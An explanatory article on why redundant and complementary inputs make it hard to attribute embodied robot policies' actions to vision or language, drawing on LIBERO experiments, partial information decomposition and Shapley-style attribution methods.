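# Why redundant and complementary inputs make multimodal perception hard to interpret in embodied AI

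## What an embodied policy takes in, and what it means to credit an input

Embodied AI is the study of agents that act through a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a wheeled robot. An agent's policy is the trained function that maps its inputs to its next action. Most policies use several types of input, called modalities, at once. The usual ones are camera images (vision), a written instruction (language), the policy's previous actions (action history), and readings of joint angles and gripper position (body state, or proprioception). Explaining why a robot moved as it did requires working out how much each modality contributed.

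Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up the soup from a table of groceries and place it in a basket, and it succeeds. If the demonstrator moved the soup in every training demonstration with this set of groceries, the success does not show whether the policy read the instruction or recognised the groceries and repeated the movement that always went with them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that when OpenVLA-OFT, a widely tested robot policy, was asked for a different object in scenes of this type, the arm completed the scene's original task in 97 to 100% of episodes.

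*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) described the problem for embodied AI in terms that researchers still use. It called multimodal perception an open question because the inputs may contain "highly complementary as well as redundant information for the task". The question dates from 2022, when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS listed the paper's abstract. Information about the action is redundant when each of two inputs supplies it on its own, as the groceries and the instruction do in the soup case. Complementary inputs together carry more information about the action than either does alone.

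The policies of that time were small networks trained on ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks in a simulated 3D environment. One task is to throw a chilled slice of tomato in the trash. A planning program generated the demonstrations, and crowd workers wrote the instructions, which give an overall goal and the steps towards it. At each step the policy received the robot's current view, its previous action and the instruction, and chose an action such as moving ahead, turning left or picking up an object. Jain and colleagues computed what share of each choice to attribute to each of the three inputs.

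### Learning from demonstrations

Robot policies of this type learn by imitation. For LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of tabletop and kitchen tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, had human experts steer a simulated arm through every task 50 times. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at a moment with the action the person chose at that moment. Training then adjusts the policy π to reproduce those actions, a method known as behavioural cloning:

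$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ is everything sensed up to time $t$, $T$ is the task, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for deviating from that action. The penalty depends only on how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, not on how it arrives at the match. If either the scene or the instruction alone is enough to predict the action, a policy can reach the same low penalty by using one, the other, or some mixture.

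The simulator's measure of success also doesn't distinguish a policy that followed the instruction from one that ignored it. It checks only whether the state of the world meets a formal condition, such as the soup being in the basket.

Each modality provides different information, with some overlap. Vision gives the current positions of objects and changes at every step, so an arm can hardly grasp anything without it. It also identifies the scene, which can reveal the task if each scene has only ever been paired with one. The instruction specifies the goal and stays constant through an episode. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put its length at dozens of tokens (the units of input that the network processes), against hundreds or thousands for the images, and they see a risk that its influence gets lost. A policy can also use an instruction merely as a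 label for the task. In the original LIBERO experiments, encodings of full task descriptions worked no better than encodings of the bare task numbers.

Action history helps because behaviour tends to continue. A robot that has just moved forward in a large maze will probably move forward again. Body state gives the hand's position without the camera and shows whether the gripper is open. It overlaps with the view from a wrist camera and with action history, since an arm's posture is largely the result of its earlier movements.

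### How a VLA produces a movement

Most robot policies now under study are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and learns to output actions through further training on robot data. An image encoder turns each camera image into a series of tokens. The instruction also becomes tokens, and the network processes the image and instruction tokens together.

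VLAs differ in how they produce movements. Some assign actions to entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the model generates actions the same way it generates text. Others add an action expert, a separate part that generates movements using information from the vision-language part. Many VLAs, with or without an action expert, produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, at each query. DeepThinkVLA, the policy studied in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), has no action expert. Its decoder outputs ten actions in one pass and receives its next query ten simulation steps later. OpenVLA-OFT produces chunks of eight actions.

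π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, does have an action expert, and the expert builds its chunks by flow matching. It begins with a chunk of pure random noise, $A^0$. Given the noisy chunk and the observation, it predicts a velocity $v$, meaning a direction in which to change all the numbers in the chunk, and takes a small step of size δ:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta v$$

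Repeated steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1 turn the noise into a usable movement. The starting noise is independent of the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through $v$, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. The random start also matters for assigning credit, because the same images and instruction can yield different chunks.

A policy has to combine its inputs somewhere in the network, a step engineers call fusion. In the simplest ALFRED policy, one network encoded the image, another encoded the instruction, and a third combined the results with the previous action near the output. Until that late layer, each modality had its own vector, so a researcher could identify one as the vision part. LIBERO's original networks already made this separation less clear. One used the instruction to modify the image features inside the image encoder,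 while another kept the instruction as a separate token until the stage that processes the sequence over time.

π0.5 fuses its inputs throughout the network using attention, the mechanism that lets each token take in information from others. According to *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026), a benchmark of robot learning from video, image and language tokens all attend to one another, and the tokens for the coming actions attend to both. After a few layers, a token that began as a patch of the image may also hold information from the word "soup". Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two routes from instruction to movement, one through the image tokens and one directly from the instruction tokens to the action tokens.

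NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a VLA, keeps its action module more separate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes 32 layers that alternate between reading the vision-language part's output and processing the movement, and that can read the language tokens only at regular intervals. The vision-language part still processes image and text together before the action module reads anything, so credit assigned to the image positions in such a network is not the same as credit assigned to vision.

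### The LIBERO suites

LIBERO began as a benchmark for robots that learn one task after another, and researchers now use it widely to fine-tune and test VLAs. It is useful for questions of credit because its task suites differ in what the instruction adds to the scene. Trinh and colleagues read these differences directly from the task files.

| Suite (ten tasks each) | Scenes | What the tasks ask for | Does the starting scene identify the task? |
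|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Ten different goals with the same objects | No |
| Object | 10 | Put one item in the basket | Yes, each scene has one task |
| Spatial | 1, with varying placements | Put a bowl on the plate | Yes, through the initial placement |
| Long | 9 | Mostly two goals in sequence or combination | Yes, in eight of the nine scenes |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, such as turning on the stove, putting the wine bottle on the rack and opening the middle drawer, all use the same table. A policy can't tell which task the user wants by looking at the table, so it needs the instruction.

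LIBERO-Object fits the soup example. Its instructions all follow the pattern "pick up the ... and place it in the basket", and each target comes with its own set of surrounding items, so the layout predicts the task. This is because the demonstrations pair each scene with only one target, although the scenes would allow others. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses the same instruction pattern with six different targets for each fixed scene.

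The tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one goal. Two identical bowls stand on the table, and the instruction identifies one by its position relative to other things. Trinh and colleagues say that language must specify which bowl to take, whereas Xie and Alanwar call the instruction redundant by construction. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone seeing the table for the first time would need the instruction, but a policy trained on the ten starting placements could learn to recognise each placement and the bowl that goes with it. The second description is the relevant one for questions about trained policies.

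### Three questions about one input

The question "How much does the instruction matter?" can be about the demonstrations, a trained policy or a single movement. Researchers often switch between these questions without saying so, and the answers can differ.

For the demonstrations, crediting the instruction means measuring how much information it carries about the action, and in particular how much it adds once the scene is known. This depends on the data, not on the network later trained on them. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LangForce* that the instruction adds little in most robot datasets, because an operator typically repeats one task many times in one fixed scene. To test what the scene alone provides, they trained a VLA on all four LIBERO suites with the instruction masked out. It succeeded on 99.6% of Object episodes, against 98.8% for the version with instructions. On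 Spatial it reached 90.2% against 97.8%, and on Long 86.0% against 92.0%. On Goal the version with instructions reached 97.4%, but the masked version reached only 9.8%, about what a policy would score by always performing the same one of the ten tasks.

A network trained without language can perform worse for reasons other than missing information, so the smaller gaps on Spatial and Long do not prove that the instruction adds anything there. The Object result is easier to interpret, since the scene was evidently enough without the instruction. The π0.5 setup in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* is an extreme case. It gives the policy the same prompt, "complete the task", every time, so the prompt cannot distinguish one task from another, and the policy has to learn which task to do from a demonstration video.

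A trained policy relies on the instruction to the extent that its output changes when the instruction changes. The data do not determine how much it does. Fang and colleagues took three VLAs trained with instructions and ran them without any. On the Object suite, where the scene alone suffices, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell only from 98.4 to 98.2%, but π0.5 dropped from 98.2 to 56.6%, and its predecessor π0 from 98.8 to 26.8%. Some of these losses may occur because an empty instruction is unlike those the policies were trained with. Still, the redundancy between scene and instruction was the same for all three policies, and they responded very differently to losing the instruction. So even if Lian and colleagues show that a policy could do without the instruction on these tasks, a particular policy may still rely on it.

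Reliance also differs from what a network retains internally. A policy may hold information about an object's position that has little effect on where the arm goes. Zhang and colleagues report such a case in π0.5. When an object is moved, the model's internal attention from the object's name follows it to the new position, but the arm mostly returns to the old one.

The third version of the question is about why the policy took a single action. For example, an arm might have gone left because of the word "soup", because of the can in the image, or because of something else about the scene. Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. π0.5 closed on the requested object in its new place in 42 of 200 episodes, and it usually went to the old place instead. These results indicate that the policy uses the current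 image some of the time. Averages over many episodes can narrow down the possible causes of a single reach, but they do not identify which one it was.

Even the 42 apparent successes were ambiguous. In two of the five tasks, the object's new position was one where a different task's target had stood during training, so the arm might have gone there because it had learned that position rather than because it had located the object. Excluding those cases left 29. This ambiguity arose even though the experimenters had rearranged the scenes so that the possible causes would send the arm to different places. In the original scenes, the object is in its usual place, so the remembered and seen positions are the same and the arm's destination can't show which one guided it.

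## Redundant, unique and synergistic information, measured in bits

Information theory can measure how much an instruction adds once the scene is known, and how much two inputs overlap. The calculations start from the probability of each combination of image $V$, instruction $L$ and action $A$ in the demonstrations, and do not involve a trained network.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the action measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing any input:

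$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. If the arm goes left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If it goes left in 95% of them, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because guessing "left" is nearly always correct. A choice among ten equally frequent tasks has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits.

The conditional entropy $H(A|V)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that the image brings about, and conditional mutual information is the further reduction from the instruction:

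$$I(A;V) = H(A) - H(A|V)$$

$$I(A;L|V) = H(A|V) - H(A|V,L)$$

Together they make up the total information that both inputs carry about the action, a relation known as the chain rule:

$$I(A;V,L) = I(A;V) + I(A;L|V)$$

The sum also works in the other order, as $I(A;L) + I(A;V|L)$. In the soup example, the groceries in the image and the instruction each identify the task, so whichever input is counted first leaves nothing for the other to add. Both sums are correct, but neither shows that the two inputs hold the same information.

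### Three equations and four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a finer division, now called partial information decomposition. It splits the total into redundant information $R$, information unique to the image $U_V$, information unique to the instruction $U_L$, and synergistic information $S$:

$$I(A;V,L) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

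$$I(A;V) = R + U_V$$

$$I(A;L) = R + U_L$$

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two of these terms with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, since neither letter is useful alone.

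Everything on the left-hand side follows from the table of probabilities. But there are three equations for four unknowns, so the table doesn't determine the four parts. Subtracting the equations from one another gives two useful combinations:

$$I(A;L|V) = U_L + S$$

$$I(A;V) + I(A;L) - I(A;V,L) = R - S$$

The information that the instruction adds to the image may be unique, synergistic or both. Co-information gives only redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero may mean that neither is present or that there are large and equal amounts of both.

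To calculate all four numbers, a researcher has to add a definition from outside these equations, usually a formula for $R$, and can then solve for the other three. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one.

### Three small cases

In each of the following cases, both inputs have two equally likely values.

When the soup case is reduced to two tasks, the layout and the instruction each identify the task. Either input alone removes the full bit of uncertainty about the action, so the other adds nothing. Therefore $I(A;L|V) = U_L + S = 0$, and since neither term can be negative, both are zero. By the same reasoning, $U_V = 0$, so $R = 1$ bit.

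In the colour case, a red block and a blue block stand on the table, one on the left and one on the right. The instruction names a colour, the image shows which side each colour is on, and the arm goes left or right. The word "red" alone leaves the direction at fifty-fifty, and so does the image alone, but together they determine it. Both individual totals are therefore zero, which forces $R$, $U_V$ and $U_L$ to zero and leaves $S = 1$.

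In the object-and-angle case, the instruction specifies which of two objects to take, and the image shows whether to grasp it from above or from the side. Each action combines an object and an angle, so there are four equally frequent actions and 2 bits to explain. Each input supplies 1 bit alone, and both together supply 2. The equations then reduce to $R = S$ and $U_V = U_L = 1 - R$, so $R$ can take any value from 0 to 1.

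One common way to settle the matter is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

$$R = \min\{I(A;V),\, I(A;L)\}$$

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it the canonical choice for Gaussian variables and an upper bound on redundancy otherwise. In the object-and-angle case, it gives $R = 1$, $S = 1$ and no unique information.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead:

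$$U_L = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(A;L|V)$$

Here $P$ is the actual distribution, and $\Delta_P$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ that match $P$ in how often each image occurs with each action and how often each instruction occurs with each action. These distributions can differ in which images occur with which instructions. The instruction's unique information is the least it adds to the image under any $Q$ in $\Delta_P$.

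In the colour case, this minimum is zero. Each input alone is independent of the action, so an arrangement in which image, instruction and action are all independent of one another satisfies both conditions. In the object-and-angle case, no rearrangement is possible because each action occurs with exactly one image value and one instruction. The minimum is therefore the actual value of $I(A;L|V)$, 1 bit, and the measure gives $U_V = U_L = 1$ with no redundancy or synergy.

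| Case | $I(A;V)$ | $I(A;L)$ | $I(A;V,L)$ | $I(A;L\mid V)$ | Minimum rule | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $R=1$ | $R=1$ |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $S=1$ | $S=1$ |
| Object and angle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $R=1,\ S=1$ | $U_V=1,\ U_L=1$ |

### Why the measures disagree

Bertschinger and colleagues base their measure on the practical idea that an input has unique information only if, in some decision, a person who sees that input can expect a higher reward than a person who sees the other one. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as requiring Alice, who holds one input, to prove that she has information the other input lacks. She can do so in the object-and-angle case, because someone who has read the instruction wins every bet on the object, while someone who has seen only the image wins half of them. For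 bets on the angle, the person who has seen the image has the same advantage.

Williams and Beer's original measure gives the opposite answer, as the minimum rule does. For each possible action, it takes the smaller of the two reductions in surprise that the inputs provide, then averages over actions. The instruction and the image each narrow four actions to two, so each provides 1 bit about every action, and the measure counts that bit as redundant. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that this does not fully capture redundancy. The two inputs are independent and rule out different actions, so they provide the same amount of information without having any content in common.

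The original answer looks less strange if the four actions are called A, B, C and D. A table of probabilities doesn't label one part of the action "object" and another "angle", and Liardi and colleagues trace much of the dispute to whether such labels should count. For a robot, though, object and angle are separate physical features of a grasp, so the reading with unique information describes the situation better.

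Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is not always the cautious choice. Suppose an arm moves only if the instruction is "start" and the image shows a clear path, with each condition true half the time and independently of the other. Each input alone then carries 0.311 bits about whether the arm moves, and both together carry 0.811. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares measures on this arrangement, known as an AND gate. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives the same result as the minimum rule, with all 0.311 bits redundant and another 0.5 synergistic. Hi-Fi, a method for rating the importance of input features, gives no redundancy, 0.311 bits of unique information for each input, and 0.189 bits of synergy. Another measure gives 0.082 bits of redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues consider both extremes defensible, because the three totals do not show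 whether the two inputs carry the same 0.311 bits of information.

They also show how much measures can differ if no part can be negative. Redundancy must be at least the balance $R - S$, or zero if the balance is negative, and at most the smaller of $I(A;V)$ and $I(A;L)$. This range is a single value when one input carries no information about the action on its own, as in the colour case, or adds none to the other, as in the soup case. In the object-and-angle case, the range runs from zero to all the information an input carries about the action.

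If one input carries more information about the action than the other, every non-negative decomposition assigns the stronger input unique information at least equal to the difference. The weaker input may also have unique information under some measures, but never under the minimum rule. In robot data, the weaker input will usually be the instruction, because it stays constant while the images and actions change. A finding that an instruction has no unique information may therefore result from the formula rather than the dataset.

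The word "complementary" is similarly ambiguous. Bertschinger and colleagues use it for synergy alone, while descriptions of robot perception tend to use it for any inputs that do more together than apart. Both the colour case and the object-and-angle case fit the wider use, and in both the instruction adds exactly 1 bit to the information from the image. But without the instruction, a robot in the object-and-angle case can still choose the right angle, and it makes sense to trace the angle to the image and the object to the instruction. In the colour case, the image alone doesn't help the robot choose the direction, and no part of the action can be traced to either input alone.

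### What an instruction is worth when the scene predicts it

The value of an instruction in training has an upper limit that does not depend on any choice of measure. Conditional mutual information is symmetric: the information that the instruction provides about the action, given the image, equals the information that the action provides about the instruction, given the image. So

$$I(A;L|V) = H(L|V) - H(L|V,A) \le H(L|V)$$

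The inequality holds because $H(L|V,A)$, the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene and action are known, cannot be negative. The information an instruction adds about the action therefore cannot exceed $H(L|V)$, the uncertainty about the instruction when only the scene is known.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this limit to how policies learn. If the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action, the lowest average penalty a policy can reach is $H(A|V,L)$ with the instruction and $H(A|V)$ without it. The difference is $I(A;L|V)$, so ignoring the instruction raises this minimum by at most $H(L|V)$. Xu and colleagues assume that $H(L|V)$ is small for most frames in robot datasets. In their example, a visible drawer suggests an instruction to open or close it. Seeing whether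 the drawer is already open would usually settle which.

Suppose that each scene occurs with two possible instructions and that an observer can predict the right one from the scene 95% of the time. The cost of ignoring the instruction is then at most

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

When the scene predicts a two-way instruction with 99% accuracy, the instruction can add at most 0.08 bits, compared with a full bit when it is unpredictable. In LIBERO-Object, the layout reveals the task, so the instruction can add no information. This is consistent with Lian and colleagues' success there without instructions.

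An instruction can add far less information about the action than the limit allows. If half of the demonstrations carry the instruction "pick up the soup" and the other half "grab the soup", nobody can predict the wording from the scene, and $H(L|V)$ is 1 bit. The movement is the same either way, so the wording adds nothing about the action. Varying the phrasing of instructions raises the limit without making them any more useful to a policy.

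In LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks on one table, the instruction can add at most 3.3 bits of information about the demonstrated actions over a whole episode, however many steps it has. This limit applies to a policy that receives everything sensed and done so far. At each step, the instruction can add only as much information about the action as the action reduces the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, and these reductions cannot add up to more than the uncertainty at the start. Most of the information comes in the first few movements, while the images still leave the task open. Once an arm has moved some way towards the stove, its position reveals the task.

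A small increase in training loss can still mean a large drop in success rate. Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions failed most Goal episodes. During training, it could infer the task from a demonstrator's half-finished movement. When it ran on its own, it had to make the first move without an earlier correct choice to copy.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to imbalance, since a demonstration pairs many frames of vision and action with a single instruction. But the number of frames does not appear in the limit. LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object both have one instruction per episode but differ in whether the first frame reveals it. To make instructions more informative, a dataset would have to pair the same starting scene with different tasks.

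The limit in bits applies to penalties based on probability, but many VLAs train with others, such as the error in the velocity that a flow-matching action expert predicts. If the scene completely determines the instruction, ignoring the instruction doesn't have to increase any penalty. If the scene predicts it imperfectly, the increase also depends on how far apart the competing movements are. For example, confusing two adjacent cans may increase the penalty much less than confusing opposite ends of the table.

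The 2025 paper concludes from its version of the limit that training will produce a policy that uses only vision, because such a policy is simpler. The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that training hardly penalises such a policy. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT behaves roughly as predicted, but π0 had not learned to ignore its language input, since its score collapsed when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction.

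### More inputs and the inconsistency results

Many policies also receive action history and body state, and each added input multiplies the number of terms. Three inputs give 18 terms but only seven equations, and four give 166 terms but only 15 equations. For eight inputs, Williams and Beer report more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ terms.

The additional terms include mixtures of redundancy and synergy. If the arm in the colour case is already moving left and the previous action is the third input, that action alone predicts the next one. The image and instruction together also predict it, though neither does by itself. One of the 18 terms covers this kind of information, which is synergistic between two inputs and redundant with a third.

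The balance between redundancy and synergy is a simpler summary, but its usual extension to three inputs can't be used to distinguish pure redundancy from pure synergy. Williams and Beer show that it gives +1 bit both when the three inputs are copies of the action and when the action depends on all three but no two of them together reveal anything about it.

A practical workaround is to merge all inputs except the instruction into one. The decomposition then has four terms again, and the limit on the instruction's value still applies, with $H(L|V)$ replaced by the uncertainty about the instruction given all the other inputs. Extra inputs can lower that uncertainty but never raise it. However, the merged version no longer shows how the image, the action history and the body state overlap.

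*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no definition of redundant, unique and synergistic information can keep three properties of ordinary mutual information at once. The first is that information is never negative. The second is that relabelling the outcomes does not change the amount of information. The third is the chain rule, by which information about an action with two components equals information about the first component plus information about the second once the first is known.

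The colour case illustrates the conflict, because the same movement has 0 bits or 1 bit of redundant information depending on which of its components is counted first. The components are the colour of the block and the side the arm goes to. If colour comes first, the image carries no information about it, so nothing is redundant. Once the colour is known, the instruction carries no further information about the side, so the total stays at 0. If the side comes first, neither input alone carries information about it, so nothing is redundant at that step. Once the side is known, both inputs reveal the colour, because the instruction names it and the image shows which block is on that side. This adds 1 bit of redundancy.

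This matters in practice for robots because their actions usually consist of several numbers for position, rotation and the gripper. If a measure's parts are non-negative and unaffected by relabelling, the redundancy values for the separate components of an action need not add up to the value for the whole action.

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) had already shown that, with three or more inputs, Williams and Beer's basic axioms, non-negative terms and the identity property cannot all hold. Under the identity property, two independent inputs have zero redundancy when the action simply reproduces both, as in the object-and-angle case. If there are three inputs of 1 bit each, any two of which determine the third, and the action reproduces all three, the total is 2 bits. Yet each input's bit is available both from that input alone and from the other two together, which makes three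 separate terms of 1 bit. These add up to 3 bits, so some other term has to be negative. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the identity property and so cannot extend to three inputs within this scheme.

*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) criticizes the list of terms itself. It constructs two systems in which, by its account, the meaning of the terms fixes their values without any formula for redundancy. Every term has the same value in both systems, but the total mutual information differs. If that is right, the terms do not determine the total. The standard definition avoids the contradiction by requiring the terms to add up to the total, as Matthias and colleagues do, but the terms must then take values in at least one of the two systems that conflict with what they are supposed to mean.

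These results don't affect the totals, the balance $R - S$ for two inputs, or the limit on the instruction's value. Riedl and Rosas add that many of the competing measures agree in practical applications, and advise choosing one to suit the data and the question. Anyone making a claim about redundancy between a robot's inputs therefore needs to state which measure they used. If the inputs include real camera images, the claim also depends on an approximation, because exact images almost never repeat and so their probabilities can't be estimated by counting.

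### Different policies for the same data

Even a complete and undisputed decomposition would describe only the probability distribution it is computed from. Van Santen and colleagues note that claims about mechanism, such as the claim that two sources act jointly on a target, need assumptions from outside the distribution. Liardi and colleagues also point out that different mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

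In the soup case, at least three policies reproduce every demonstration. One chooses the task from the groceries and ignores the instruction. Another reads the instruction and uses the image only to guide the hand to the named item. A third checks whether the groceries and the instruction indicate the same task and moves only if they do. All three reach the same training penalty, and the redundant information is 1 bit for each.

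Recording the policies' own actions instead of the demonstrator's doesn't help, because all three policies act identically on these scenes. Their actions differ only when someone sets out the groceries that usually appear with the soup but asks for the milk. The first policy then picks up the soup, the second picks up the milk, and the third doesn't move.

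## Why credit for one decision has no single correct division

Even if we know how a policy responds to every combination of inputs, we may still not be able to say how much of one decision was due to language. Two policies small enough to write out in full illustrate this. Each receives an image and an instruction, represented by the numbers $v$ and $l$. A value of 1 means the input points to the soup, and 0 means it is blank. The output is 1 if the arm reaches for the soup and 0 if it stays still.

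$$f_{\text{either}}(v,l) = v + l - vl \qquad\qquad f_{\text{both}}(v,l) = vl$$

The either-suffices policy reaches when at least one input points to the soup, while the both-needed policy reaches only when both do. When $v = l = 1$, both policies reach. Neither moves at the baseline, where both inputs are blank, so for each policy there is one unit of output to divide between the image and the instruction.

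### Different methods, different answers

The most direct method is to remove the instruction and see whether the arm still reaches. The arm still reaches under the either-suffices policy, a loss of 0, but stops under the both-needed policy, a loss of 1. Adding only the instruction to blank inputs gives the opposite result, a gain of 1 for the either-suffices policy and 0 for the both-needed policy. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls the loss from removing an input its in-context effect and the gain from adding it alone its standalone effect.

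Gradient times input scores an input without removing it. It multiplies the input's value by the slope of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. For the instruction, the slope is $1 - v$ under the either-suffices policy and $v$ under the both-needed policy. At $v = l = 1$, the instruction's scores are therefore 0 and 1, the same as with removal. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the method as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact here because each policy is a straight-line function of either input with the other held fixed, which a neural network usually isn't.

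A slope of zero can be misleading, since the output may have levelled off at a high value that the input helped to produce. One remedy is to compare the input with a reference. DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), passes differences from a reference through the network and can assign credit where the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance that the input has moved. At a fraction α of the way, both inputs equal α, so the instruction receives

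$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \quad\text{(either suffices)} \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \quad\text{(both needed)}$$

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint gain among players. The inputs join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in output at the moment it joins. An input's Shapley value is its average over all $M!$ orders of the $M$ inputs:

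$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[F(S^R\cup\{i\}) - F(S^R)\big]$$

Here $S^R$ is the set of inputs that come before input $i$ in order $R$, and $F$ is the output when only the listed inputs are present. The first input to join receives the whole unit under the either-suffices policy, and the last receives it under the both-needed policy. Each input is first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so both inputs get ½ under either policy.

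The interaction term measures how much one input's effect depends on the other. It equals the in-context effect minus the standalone effect:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

| Method | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 0 each | 1 each |
| Add one input to a blank | 1 each | 0 each |
| Gradient times input | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients | ½ each | ½ each |
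| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

### What an even split hides

Integrated gradients and Shapley values cannot distinguish the two policies, and neither can any other method that satisfies the two axioms below. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms that only Shapley values satisfy. One requires the credits to add up to the output being explained, and another requires interchangeable inputs to receive equal credit. The image and the instruction are interchangeable in both policies, so with one unit of credit to divide, these two axioms alone give each input ½.

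In the formulas, the either-suffices policy has a term of 1 for the image, a term of 1 for the instruction and a joint term of −1. The both-needed policy has only a joint term of +1. Shapley values divide every joint term evenly among its members, whether the interaction is redundant or synergistic, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out. Each input therefore gets 1 − ½ = ½ in the either-suffices policy and 0 + ½ = ½ in the both-needed policy, so the Shapley values don't distinguish the two policies.

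The interaction term keeps the sign that the division loses. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets it as synergy minus redundancy, so, like the balance in bits, it shows only which of the two dominates. A third policy illustrates the problem. Suppose the output is the average of the two toy policies' outputs:

$$\tfrac12(v + l - vl) + \tfrac12\,vl = \tfrac12(v+l)$$

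The joint terms cancel, and the interaction is zero. This policy gives the same output for all four input combinations as one that adds half of each input, although half of its computation is redundant and the other half is synergistic. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can tell the two policies apart. Each input's Shapley value is again ½.

A negative interaction can also have two quite different causes if the baseline is an average over many inputs instead of a blank. Suppose all four combinations of $v$ and $l$ are equally frequent in the background. If the either-suffices policy receives $v = l = 1$, it reaches, and the instruction is redundant because the image alone is enough. If the both-needed policy receives the instruction but a blank image, it doesn't reach, because the missing image prevents the instruction from having any effect. In both decisions, the instruction alone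 raises the average output by ¼ and removing it from the full input changes nothing, so the interaction is −¼.

Oh separates these cases by also measuring what the remaining inputs achieve without the instruction. For the either-suffices policy, the image raises the average output by ¼, so Oh labels the instruction "redundant". For the both-needed policy, the blank image lowers it by ¼, so the label is "gated". In Oh's tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, but the labels identified them in about three quarters of cases. The models were built for tables of data, and Oh does not claim to detect interactions better than existing methods. For a robot, the distinction determines what to repair. A redundant instruction may mean that the policy is using a scene shortcut, performing the task it associates with the scene, while a gated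 instruction may mean only that the camera can't see the object.

With more than two inputs, the interaction term is no longer unique either. If any one of three inputs is enough for the decision, the interaction between two of them is −1 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to −½, whereas the Shapley–Taylor index weights them differently and gives −⅔. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares such indices and shows that they satisfy different sets of axioms. For example, the terms of the Shapley–Taylor index are guaranteed to add up to the total output, unlike those of the Shapley interaction index.

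### Counting the inputs

Suppose an engineer adds a second camera to the robot with the either-suffices policy, so that the instruction or either camera's image is enough on its own for the reach. Each of the three inputs comes first in a third of the orders in which they can be added, so each receives a Shapley value of ⅓. The instruction's share falls from ½ to ⅓, although the robot makes the same movement and would still make it with the instruction alone. Integrated gradients also give each input ⅓.

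Adding a spare camera can also raise the instruction's share of the credit. If the arm needs the instruction and at least one of two camera images, the instruction receives the credit in every order where it doesn't come first. That is two thirds of the orders, so the instruction's share is ⅔ and each camera's is ⅙. With a single camera, when the arm needed both inputs, the instruction's share was ½.

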